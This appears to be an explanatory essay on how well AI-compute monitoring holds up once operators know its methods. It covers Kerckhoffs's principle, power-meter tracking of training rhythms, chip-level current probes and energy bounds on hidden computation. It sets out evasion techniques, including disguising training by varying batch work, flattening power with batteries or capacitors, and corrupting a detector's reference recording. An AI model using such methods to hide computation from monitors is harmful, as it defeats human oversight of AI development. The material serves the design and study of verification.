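# How well AI-compute monitoring works once its methods are public

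## What does it mean for compute monitoring to survive publication of its methods?

Compute monitoring is the effort to find out who runs large AI computations, where, and for what purpose. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. AI models run on specialised chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast network links. The chips do two kinds of work. In training, a developer builds a model by repeatedly adjusting it on data; in inference, someone runs the finished model to get answers. Most chips that can do inference can also train, which makes it harder to restrict one while allowing the other.

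Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10^25 FLOP. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 290,000 days to do that much computation. Ten thousand such chips would need about a month and, at more than a kilowatt each including cooling, would draw more than ten megawatts. A computation of that size needs a chip supplier, a building and a power connection, all of which leave traces.

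The operator is the party that runs the chips, and the monitor is the party that wants to know what the chips are doing. A government that restricts chip exports wants to know whether chips it licensed for one country ended up in another. A regulator that requires companies to report large training runs wants to know whether the reports are complete. States that agreed to limit AI development would want to check on one another. An intelligence service, or an outside researcher with access to satellite pictures, may want early warning that a company or government is assembling far more computing power than it admits to.

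Operators also vary in how hard they resist monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to be able to halt AI development by treaty, says in its *Summary* of its own verification research that domestic companies are usually less adversarial, and less willing to break the law, than foreign states. MIRI also grants that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Training compute remains a popular target for monitoring because large-scale training has distinctive physical signs, such as heavy traffic between chips.

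The methods behind all these monitors are hard to keep secret. Researchers publish them, treaties have to describe them, employees take their knowledge of them to new jobs, and operators who get caught learn something about how they were detected. How well a monitor works at first therefore doesn't establish how well it will work once its methods are known.

### The signals

A signal is anything observable that carries information about AI computation. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use the first five on its own; arms-control negotiators call these "national technical means". The next three require the other side to let inspectors in, and the last two require chip makers to build something into the hardware. The right-hand column gives the kinds of evasion that Wasil and colleagues list.

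| Method | What the monitor looks at | Kinds of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling units and heat, seen from above | Underground sites, concealed cooling |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from insiders | Internal secrecy, a very small organisation |
| Energy monitoring | Power flowing to a site | Masked consumption, siting inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Imports of chips and components | Domestic manufacture, older chips |
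| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Chips, serial numbers, activity logs | Hidden hardware, doctored logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Machines, floor space, output | Hidden production capacity |
| AI developer inspections | Code, documents, staff interviews | Hidden code, work moved to an unregistered organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Altered hardware, false location |
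| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses that the chip itself detects | Altered firmware, training spread across sites |

The ten make a reasonable starting list, though they leave out what cloud companies know about their own customers. MIRI adds two ways of checking what known chips are doing. One is to classify workloads from outside by their power draw and network traffic. The other is re-execution: the monitor runs part of the declared computation again, on hardware that both sides trust, and sees whether the result matches. (Declared computation is whatever the operator has reported to the monitor.)

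Wasil and colleagues assume throughout that somebody is actively hiding something, but they describe each evasion in only a few words and don't estimate how often it would succeed or what it would cost. That is reasonable for a survey, and they call for follow-up exercises in which one team invents evasions, a second team repairs the methods, and the first team tries again. Until someone runs such exercises, a monitor choosing between a power meter and a customs database has a list of possible evasions but no way to judge how serious each one is.

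### The cryptographers' test

Cryptographers settled on a standard for a version of this problem in the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (Paris, 1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to memorise the key, the small secret that sets up the cipher for their use, and change it whenever they like.

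He used "secret" to mean the material part of the system, its tables, code dictionaries and machines, and expressly excluded the key. He reasoned that an army that issues a code dictionary to many officers risks losing it whenever any of them fights, even if none of them is a traitor. He concluded that the French army should give up secret methods altogether and accept only a procedure that it could teach openly in its military schools and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

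Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned the requirement into a mathematical assumption. He defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each possible key, together with the probability of choosing each key. The enemy knows the family and the probabilities but not which key the sender chose. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and in the long run realistic, since a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He compared it with game theory, where each player assumes that the opponent discovers his strategy. A player whose strategy is to roll a die can tolerate this discovery, because it does not reveal the result of the roll.

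Shannon made two other points that apply directly to monitoring. If the enemy really is unsure which of several ciphers is in use, the analyst can treat that choice as part of the key and assign each cipher a probability. A system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy has the same information as the intended reader.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computer security in general, including "open design" among the design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, which the security engineer Adam Shostack quotes in *Friday Star Wars*, protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that open design lets outsiders review a mechanism without weakening it and lets sceptical users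 satisfy themselves that it is good enough. The second reason also applies to treaties, since a state that lets an instrument into its data centres will want to know what it measures.

### What plays the part of the key

Publication is a harder test for a monitoring method than for a cipher, because the operator being monitored produces the signal. In cryptography, the defender writes the message and the enemy only reads what he intercepts. A monitored operator decides what the chips run, when they run it and where they are located, and if it knows the monitor's rule, it can make all of these choices with the rule in mind. Here, an informed operator is one that knows the monitor's method, instruments and alarm threshold, and adapts to them.

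Suppose a monitor meters a data centre's power supply and uses software that raises an alarm when the readings look like training. Once the monitor has published the software and the threshold, the operator can run the same software on its own readings and change the workload until the alarm stays quiet. This is Shannon's system with a single key, because the operator has nothing left to guess. The monitor could write new software, but that is a new method, and the operator will eventually know that one too.

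Other signals do contain something that works like a key. An inspected party may know how many visits a treaty allows each year (New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18) without knowing which day the inspectors will come or which racks they will open. The clearest case is re-execution, where the key is the monitor's random choice of which segments of the operator's computation log to re-run, and the monitor can easily make a new choice each time. Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator falsifies 1% of the segments, and that the monitor re-runs 300 at random and always spots a false one. The chance of catching the operator is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, even if the operator has read the monitor's entire manual.

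An operator that knows the rule can still respond by falsifying only 0.1% of the log. The chance of detection then drops to about 26%, but the operator hides only a tenth as much. The calculation also assumes that the log records every computation, and chips the monitor doesn't know about produce no segments to sample.

The rules for flagging a shipment or a payment in customs and financial records have no secret key, so an importer who knows them can try to avoid being flagged. But inspectors can also open some unflagged shipments at random. With whistleblowers, the source's identity must stay secret. The reporting scheme works better if everyone knows it exists, but the monitor cannot replace an exposed source as it would a leaked password.

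Chips that report their own location or activity sign their messages with a key, a number stored in the silicon. Although this gives them an actual key to keep secret, they are in one respect the most vulnerable monitoring method, because the operator has both the chip and the key in its own building for years. Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy would capture the machine while the key stayed in the officer's head. MIRI warns that manufacturers did not design current chip security to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake the chip's location.

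A signal can also do without a key if it rests on something the operator cannot cheaply change. The law professor Peter Swire gives the example of a high wall in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). The wall keeps attackers out even though they can see it from far off and judge exactly how strong it is. Similarly, a ten-megawatt computation gives off about ten megawatts of heat whether or not the operator knows about thermal cameras. The operator can partly control where the heat goes and what the site looks like from the air, but only at some expense. Kerckhoffs would have allowed this kind of security, since his first requirement was that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, "if not mathematically".

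A signal can survive publication only if an operator that has read all the methods still lacks information it needs to evade the monitor, or would still find evasion expensive. Otherwise, the monitor relies on the operator's ignorance of its methods.

### Degradation, evasion cost and recovery

The detection rate is the share of real violations that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that do. Write d₀ for the detection rate against operators who do not know the method, and d₁ for the rate against informed ones. Degradation is then

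D = d₀ − d₁, with the false-alarm rate held fixed.

The last condition matters because a monitor whose detector has started to miss things can always catch more by lowering the alarm threshold. This doesn't really restore the method's performance, because it also flags more innocent operators. If the monitor watches 1,000 honest sites, it has ten innocent operators to investigate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 200 at 20%.

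Measured values of d₁ may also be too high. A test team that plays the informed operator for a few weeks will probably find weaker evasions than a state with a budget and several years would. The measured value is therefore closer to a ceiling on d₁ than to an estimate of it, and the true degradation may be larger than the measured one.

Degradation alone can also make monitoring look worse than it is, because evasion usually burdens the operator. The second measure is the size of that burden, in money, delay, lost computing speed and the number of people who have to keep quiet. If disguising a training run means running the chips at 60% of their normal speed, a run of 100 days takes 167. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. The 67 extra days help with that even if the meter itself never raises an alarm, because they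 delay the advantage and allow more time for other signals to reveal the run. Some operators will also decide that the burden is too great and not cheat. Detection rates leave out this benefit because they cover only violations that take place.

The third measure is recovery, which is how quickly and cheaply the monitor can restore its detection rate once it learns that its method is public. Drawing a new random sample takes seconds, and retraining a classifier on new data takes perhaps weeks. Replacing a flawed mechanism inside chips installed around the world could take as long as the chips last, and the flaw may allow a class break, in which a single attack defeats every device of the same design. Separate keys limit the damage because, as Swire puts it, a thief who finds one user's key is no closer to finding anybody else's.

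Designers tend to overestimate how easily even a good key can be changed. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a mediocre cipher would do, since the army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs agreed that a changeable key was essential, but he called it "un avantage trompeur" (a deceptive advantage) that nobody should count on amid the upheavals of a long campaign. The same concern applies to any monitoring scheme that plans to respond to a breach by reissuing credentials to several million chips held by unwilling operators.

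An invented example shows how the first measure changes a choice between two detectors with the same false-alarm rate:

| | Uninformed operators | Informed operators | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 20% | 75 points |
| Detector B | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

In an ordinary benchmark, where nobody is trying to evade detection, A's detection rate is 15 points higher than B's. If p is the probability that the operator knows the method, A's expected detection rate is 95 − 75p and B's is 80 − 5p. The two are equal when 70p = 15, so B is better when p exceeds 15/70, or about 21%. When p is 50%, B leads by 20 points. In general, the break-even probability is A's initial lead divided by how many more points A loses than B when the operator knows the method.

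A probability of 21% is not high for a method that has to stay in use for years. If the chance of a leak is 5% each year, independently, the cumulative chance is 18.5% after four years and 22.6% after five, by which point A has lost its advantage. The value of p also differs between operators. Those with the most to hide are likely to have the best intelligence services or engineers, so a monitor concerned mainly with them should use their p rather than an average.

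Detector A can also mislead the monitor when it raises no alarm. Suppose that one site in ten is in violation and that the false-alarm rate is 1%. If A stays quiet, the chance that the site is in violation is about 0.6% when the operator is uninformed and about 8% when the operator is informed. A monitor who has not heard about the leak will therefore underestimate the chance of a violation by a factor of nearly fifteen. For detector B, the two figures are 2.2% and 2.7%. B's silence is less reassuring when the operator is uninformed, but it depends little on whether the operator is informed, which the monitor is badly placed to know.

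### The case against openness

A monitor does not necessarily do better by publishing its methods. The most developed argument for this comes from Swire, who had worked on wiretapping and encryption policy in the Clinton White House. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships, and the 2001 draft argues that both are right in their own circumstances. A hidden defence, such as a pit covered with leaves, works well against a first attack but badly when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned.

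Secrecy does little to protect firewalls and mass-market software, because anyone can buy a copy and attack it repeatedly. But Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because a burglar can pass a hidden camera a dozen times without learning that it is there. He concluded that the case for openness about firewalls does not extend to wiretaps or intrusion detection, at least on grounds of security alone. Three years later, replying to Shostack (2004) in *Swire on Disclosure*, he still called surveillance the one clear area where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret. Compute monitoring is surveillance, so the exception seems to cover it.

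Swire's conditions apply differently to different signals, and the condition that best distinguishes them is whether the operator can practise evasion. The Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* restates his argument in those terms: secrecy is of little use when an attacker can probe the system easily, and makes more sense when probing is difficult or impossible. An operator that owns ten thousand chips with a reporting function can experiment on some of them in a laboratory indefinitely, so secrecy is of little use there, as with mass-market software. An importer learns a little each time customs officers stop a shipment or let one through. An operator watched by satellite learns nothing from the satellite, and a failed attempt at concealment may lead to sanctions before the operator understands what went wrong.

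How the monitor uses its findings matters just as much, because using them can reveal the method. In Swire's example, a defender who posts the camera's pictures on the internet gives away the camera angle. Swire also cites the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico that British intelligence decrypted during the First World War. The British made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government to hide that they were reading German codes. An intelligence service that only wants information can keep its methods hidden in this way. But a regulator who takes a company to court, or a treaty body that accuses a member, has to show evidence, which reveals to every other operator how the method works.

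There are few operators of large data centres, but they could learn of flaws from one another because they hire from the same pool of engineers and buy from the same suppliers. Swire advises assuming that a determined and resourceful adversary knows about any known flaw. The summary of *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) also covers defenders. Disclosure helps them little when they have a chain of command and can inform their own people privately, as an army can, and more when they are numerous third parties with no private channel between them. A single intelligence agency watching a foreign state is like the army, while a treaty with dozens of members, or a loose community of outside researchers, is closer to the third parties.

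In terms of the example above, Swire's conditions explain how fast p rises. Shostack objected that how much attackers learn is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that a defender who guesses too low makes bad decisions. Swire agreed that estimating this is often hard. That is a serious concession for a choice like the one between A and B, because the case for A depends on knowing that p is under 21%.

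Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, asked whether openness makes any difference on average. His paper *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* starts with a system that has many bugs, where bug i survives t hours of random testing with probability e^(−Eᵢt). After long testing and repair, the chance that the next test breaks the system is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start. If the design is closed so that every bug becomes λ times harder to find, the attacker's success rate falls to K/(λt). But if the defender's own testers worked under the same handicap, their t hours were worth only t/λ. Replacing t with t/λ gives K/t again, because secrecy has slowed both sides equally.

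For a detector, read "blind spot" for "bug". The theorem then says that hiding the method gains the monitor nothing, provided that there are enough blind spots for statistics to apply, that they are independent, that people find them at random, and that the monitor fixes each one as soon as it turns up. Compute monitoring meets these conditions poorly:

- A simple alarm threshold may have one or two blind spots and not hundreds, so that a single discovery settles the matter.
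- Blind spots are unlikely to be independent. An operator that has learned to make training resemble some other workload has probably defeated several classifiers at once. Anderson's own example is the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, which sat in relative obscurity for most of two decades. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.
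- Operators do not search at random. They look where the reward is.
- Repairs are slow. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and IBM could at least send out a patch. Wasil and colleagues point out that many advanced chips are already in circulation with no monitoring functions in them at all.

When the conditions fail, one side gains, and it may be the attacker. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson's earlier version of the argument, gives the extreme case of a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one after about a thousand hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has roughly a one in a thousand chance of having found that same bug first. A monitor whose detector has many small blind spots is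 in the defender's position, and publishing the details shortens the attacker's search.

Publication can also improve monitoring. Anderson notes that hostile testers find far more flaws than testers on the vendor's payroll, and publication is the cheapest way to attract them. But this helps only if the monitor can act on their reports, which it can't do if its instruments are fixed by treaty language that took three years to negotiate.

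The objection succeeds against a rule that monitors should always publish, but Kerckhoffs's principle is not that rule. Fabien Petitcolas, who put the 1883 article online, points out that the principle only requires designers to treat the method as public while creating it. A monitor can follow Swire and keep its thresholds secret, and still choose between detectors by d₁, cost of evasion and speed of recovery. It then treats whatever secrecy adds, up to 75 points for detector A, as a bonus that may disappear without warning.

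## Can a power meter catch hidden computation when the operator knows the detector?

A monitor can clamp its own sealed power meter around a data centre's supply cable, so it doesn't have to trust power readings from the chips, which pass through software the operator controls. But the operator also controls everything behind the meter, including any equipment between the chips and the cable. Because the meter has no secret key, it is useful against an informed operator only if changing the power draw is expensive.

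### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. Each computes on its own share of the data for a fraction of a second, then they all stop to exchange the results they need for the next iteration. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports power readings from a large training job. Chips drew close to their rated maximum while computing and could drop close to idle while communicating, and the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). Since the chips' power draw rises and falls together, the swings add up. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

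Power draw during inference has no such regular rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the serving software adds and removes them at every step, so successive steps differ in length. Separate copies of a model also serve different users without waiting for one another. If the power draw of 10,000 chips swings in step, the total swing is 10,000 times that of a single chip, but if the chips swing independently, it is only about 100 times as large, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows with the square root of their number.

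Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a modest meter on a whole facility could detect this rhythm. Companies keep their facility-scale recordings private, so they simulated the power draw, adapting a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) had built in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study how AI training affects electricity grids. In the simulated facility, one large training run takes 90% of the peak power and eight small training jobs share the rest. The large run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, computes for 55–80% of each cycle, and draws about 30% less power for the remainder. In the version where the operator is honest, inference replaces the large run.

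Ko and Zhu based their training figures on published measurements. The inference half of the simulation has weaker support because Kimpson and his co-authors built it from what is known about serving software and have not checked it against real recordings. They made it noisy so that it would be hard to tell from training.

### Following the rhythm as it drifts

The obvious detector looks for a single frequency at which the power swings stand out. It has trouble with real training runs because the time per iteration drifts. An iteration finishes only when the slowest chip does, and an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. Over five minutes of readings, this drift spreads the power swings across many frequencies, so they no longer stand out at any of them.

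Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a tracking method from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and compares each strength with the median for that frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The score of a path is

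V = (1/36) × [sum of ln(strength ÷ median) − number of frequency steps moved between frames],

where one step is 1/16 Hz. The tracker can follow a strong rhythm up and down the band because the strength it gains outweighs the penalty for moving. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps about at random, so a path that chases it loses more in penalties than it gains. There are 23^36 possible paths, but a standard procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all. The monitor sets the alarm threshold at the score that only 1% of honest recordings exceed.

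When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs, even if the rhythm drifted across most of the band. An approximation to the theoretically best test did at most four percentage points better. The usual fixed-frequency detector caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm drifted by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. A more elaborate fixed-frequency test never caught more than 3%.

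The meter can be simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, and detection falls to 32%. With only one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. Two readings a second are enough partly because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast signals before sampling. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second. Utility records kept at intervals of several minutes contain no information about these cycles.

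### What an informed operator can do about it

The paper tests evasion under an assumption close to Kerckhoffs's, that the operator knows everything about the detector and the meter except the random noise in the readings. This noise is far too small to protect the monitor.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm, using 46 settings in all. The tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the 46 settings. Inserting random pauses between iterations hid at most 24% of windows and made training take 159% longer, so a 100-day run would take 259 days. Slowly shifting the rhythm hid no more than 3%. Diluting the run with other jobs, moving its frequency within the band and filling its pauses with other computation hid nothing.

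The exception was extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration. One form hid 55% of windows from the tracker and another hid 73%. This never leaves the chips idle, so the operator loses no computing speed. Varying the work also hid up to 88% of windows from the fixed-frequency tests, which do well on a benchmark but badly once the operator has read about them.

Instead, the operator's model learns less from each example. A training run adjusts the model after each batch of data, and in a very large batch the later examples mostly repeat what the earlier ones have already shown. In the paper's model of batch size, progress per example is proportional to 1/(B + N), where B is the batch size and N measures how noisy the data are. N was about 14 in the paper's own small runs, where a normal batch had size 8. Raising the batch size to 64 would therefore cut progress per example from 1/22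 to 1/78 of a unit, a factor of about 3.5.

In a test on a small language model with 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the disguise that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more compute overall than honest training to reach the same quality, and the one that hid 73% needed 93% more. Retuning the training settings lowered the 93% only to 81%. At 93%, a 100-day run takes 193 days on the same chips, or needs nearly twice as many chips to finish on time. Other signals might reveal the longer run or the extra chips.

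It is unclear whether the disguise would require as much extra data in frontier training. If N is much larger than the batches, progress per example barely depends on batch size, so the disguise needs little extra data. The paper's formula puts the extra data needed for the 55% form at 184% when N is 8 but at 53% when N is 128. The paper also tests the strategies only one at a time, so a patient operator could probably find something better.

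### From five-minute windows to whole runs

Frontier training lasts for weeks or months, so the monitor gets many chances to detect it. If each five-minute window independently had a 27% chance of detecting the training, a run would almost certainly set off the detector within a day. But a day has 288 windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest facility would also set it off about three times a day. The monitor needs a rule for combining windows that doesn't eventually flag every honest facility.

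The rule in the paper works like a series of fair bets. The monitor compares each window's score with the scores of 5,000 honest windows and calculates p, roughly the share of honest windows that scored at least as high. It then converts p into a multiplier,

e = 1/(2√p),

and keeps a running product of the multipliers. In an honest facility, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√p) over that range is exactly 1. The monitor is therefore like a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything on one fair bet after another. The chance that such a gambler ever turns the dollar into 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the game lasts. So if the monitor raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, it will accuse at most about one honest facility in 1,000, and it can look at the product as often as it likes.

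A typical honest window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.71. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 honest ones multiplies it by 35, and two of those in a row are enough to raise an alarm after ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the rule raised three false alarms, which is consistent with its stated false-alarm rate.

The rule was tested on 200 simulated day-long runs for each form of the work-variation disguise. It caught 68% of runs using the higher-overhead form within an hour and all within six hours. For the lower-overhead, more effective form, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day.

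Most of the remaining 13% would probably escape however long the monitor watched. A run keeps roughly the same rhythm all day, and at some rhythms the disguise works in nearly every window. For 25 of the 200 runs, the product didn't grow on average, so more time would not help. The 87% detection rate comes from runs with randomly drawn rhythms. An informed operator would look for a rhythm the tracker handles badly, as far as the operator's model and network allow, so the detection rate against such an operator is likely to be lower.

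### When the grid wants the same signal gone

None of the eight strategies uses a battery. An energy store between the chips and the meter could discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate, so the meter would record a steady draw. The operator would lose no training speed but would pay for the equipment, its wear, and the energy lost in each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this option but leave it out of their simulation.

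This gap is serious because operators have a good reason to buy such equipment even if they have nothing to hide. Large, regular swings in demand can set generators and long transmission lines oscillating. Choukse and colleagues report that utilities typically limit power swings between 0.1 and 20 Hz. The tracker searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so utilities are asking data centres to suppress the swings it is meant to detect.

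Operators already even out their power draw in several ways. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* reports that engineers training Meta's Llama models wrote a command that runs dummy computations, and that the AI company xAI chose batteries for its Colossus site in Memphis. Some NVIDIA chips can hold their power above a floor of up to 90% of the rated maximum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, that setting increased energy use by 10.5%.

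Newer NVIDIA racks also contain capacitors, which store and release small amounts of energy quickly. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, they hold 65 joules per chip. In a test while a language model was training, they cut the peak draw from the grid by 30% and removed most of the variation. According to Jensen and colleagues, the capacitors can smooth dips lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. That fits a chip whose power drops almost to nothing, since 65 joules can supply 1,000 watts for 65 milliseconds.

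The capacitors might last much longer against a shallower swing like the one in the simulation. Suppose a chip draws 1,000 watts for 0.7 seconds and then 700 watts for 0.3 seconds. Its average draw is 910 watts, so to keep the supply level, an energy store has to add 90 watts for 0.7 seconds, or 63 joules. Hardware already sold to help the grid could flatten this cycle almost completely if all of its energy were usable and its controller allowed it.

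EasyRider, Jensen and colleagues' Stanford prototype, combines a filter with a battery at each rack to spread a sudden drop in power over tens of seconds, without changing the training software. The power design in NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* also combines capacitors with longer-lasting batteries to isolate the grid from the chips' power swings. Looking for faster fluctuations would probably not solve the monitor's problem. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that training can also produce fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz, but Choukse and colleagues point out that high frequencies are easier to filter out than low ones.

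Partial smoothing has a limited effect on detection. In the simulation, equipment that halved the power swing at the training frequency lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90–100% of the swing near the middle of the frequency band cut the rate to between 45% and 63%.

The monitor can respond by metering the power between the store and the chips, where the swings are still intact, or by metering the store itself, which must charge and discharge in time with the training. This takes only a few more meters if the operator uses one large battery for the whole site, but if the storage is in the racks, every rack needs a meter. A 100-megawatt site with 100-kilowatt racks would need about 1,000. An ordinary hardware upgrade could therefore undermine a treaty that allows only one meter, at the site's main cable.

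### Moving the probe to the chip

A monitor that can reach individual chips gets a much more detailed signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training is a brief dip in current when the chip updates the model's parameters, because this step is limited mostly by memory. The dip occurs even when the chip has no other chips to wait for.

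Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. This reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which they report slowdowns, so a 100-day run would take 139 to 326 days. After they added examples of other disguises to the classifier's training data, it caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the four disguises. The disguise that was hardest to detect updated only a small set of add-on parameters (a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and surrounded the updates with ordinary inference. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of these recordings, depending on the model. When they added a rule that looks for the dip in power, detection rose to at least 98%.

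This recovery was quick by the previous section's definition, because the repair needed no new hardware. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after they had seen the disguise, and nobody has yet designed a disguise against the rule. The 98% detection rate therefore applies to an operator that knows the previous version of the method.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that records the current while the chip does the work the operator has declared, and later flags anything that looks different. This method doesn't require guessing how the operator will disguise hidden training. An operator that knows the method must make its hidden training resemble particular declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training. In tests on an H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically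 within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The detector's weak point is its reference recording, because the operator controls the chip while the monitor records its power use. When training made up about 5% of the recording that sets the alarm threshold, detection of the best-hidden kind of training fell to zero. The detector also raised fewer alarms on honest work, so the monitor had no sign that it had failed. Kimpson recommends that monitors witness the recording and regularly test the detector with known training that closely resembles the declared work. His tests used one chip and a small model, and the operator adapted to the detector only by corrupting the recording, so the results don't establish a detection rate against an informed operator.

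### Innocent loads that look like training

An alarm from the facility meter shows that something is running with a training-like rhythm, but that something may not be model training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five loads that are not training, including a repeating loop of ordinary computation, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and a chip's power controller oscillating around its target. Three classifiers each flagged all five loads in at least 97% of recordings. One load performed every step of training and then discarded the result. Its power trace is the same as that of real training, so no detector that relies on the trace can distinguish the two, however fast the meter samples.

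An operator that wants to hide training has no reason to run such a decoy, but honest operators might set off false alarms by accident. Servers that only process incoming prompts, or that evaluate a model on a long list of questions, could easily produce a regular rhythm in their power draw. The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to sites whose honest work resembles the simulated inference. A monitor could list the rhythms that honest work produces at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with known instrument noise, but an operator that knew the list could shift its training rhythm to one of the ignored frequencies.

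A similar problem arises if the rules allow some training. Many proposals restrict only runs above a certain amount of computation, so a power pattern typical of training is not in itself evidence of a violation. The monitor also has to know how much computation took place.

### How much computation ran?

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might reveal hidden computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much undeclared work an operator could do without the energy total revealing it. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the monitor could confirm by other means, such as re-execution, that the declared work really ran.

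Detecting hidden computation with a power meter is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip keeps the data and the voltage it runs at. The operator controls all of these, and a power meter doesn't measure any of them separately. In measurements on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, the same multiplication in a 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the values involved. Multiplying zeros takes little energy because few transistors have to switch.

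Let L and H be the lowest and highest energy per declared operation, q the lowest energy per hidden operation, and W the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, such as idle power and cooling. The operator declares N operations and secretly performs X more. The monitor can object only if the total exceeds the most that honest work could have used. An operator that does its declared work as cheaply as possible therefore has (H − L)N joules to spare, plus W from keeping the other uses low. Each hidden operation costs at least q, so

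X ≤ [(H − L)N + W]/q.

Now divide by M, the number of declared-format operations the chip could perform in the same period at full speed. Write h for N/M, the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. Then

X/M ≤ s·h + b, where s = (H − L)/q and b = W/(qM).

More declared work gives more cover. But it also leaves less time on the chip for anything else. If hidden work can run γ times as fast as declared work, because it uses a simpler number format, the remaining time allows

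X/M ≤ γ(1 − h).

The first limit rises with h and the second falls, so the operator hides most where they meet. Setting s·h + b = γ(1 − h) gives h = (γ − b)/(s + γ), and the largest amount it can hide is

β = γ(s + b)/(s + γ).

For the A100, the cheapest hidden operation used an 8-bit format and cost 0.51 picojoules, so s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 = 2.14. The chip's other power use could vary by 41.2 watts. At the chip's full 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the cheapest hidden work would draw 159 watts, so b = 41.2/159 = 0.26. The 8-bit format runs twice as fast, so γ = 2. The result is

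β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) = 1.16,

which occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity.

A β of 1 means the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to everything the chip could have done in the declared format. At 1.16, it can't rule out slightly more than that, on top of the declared work, because the chip could spend the remaining 58% of its time in a format that runs twice as fast.

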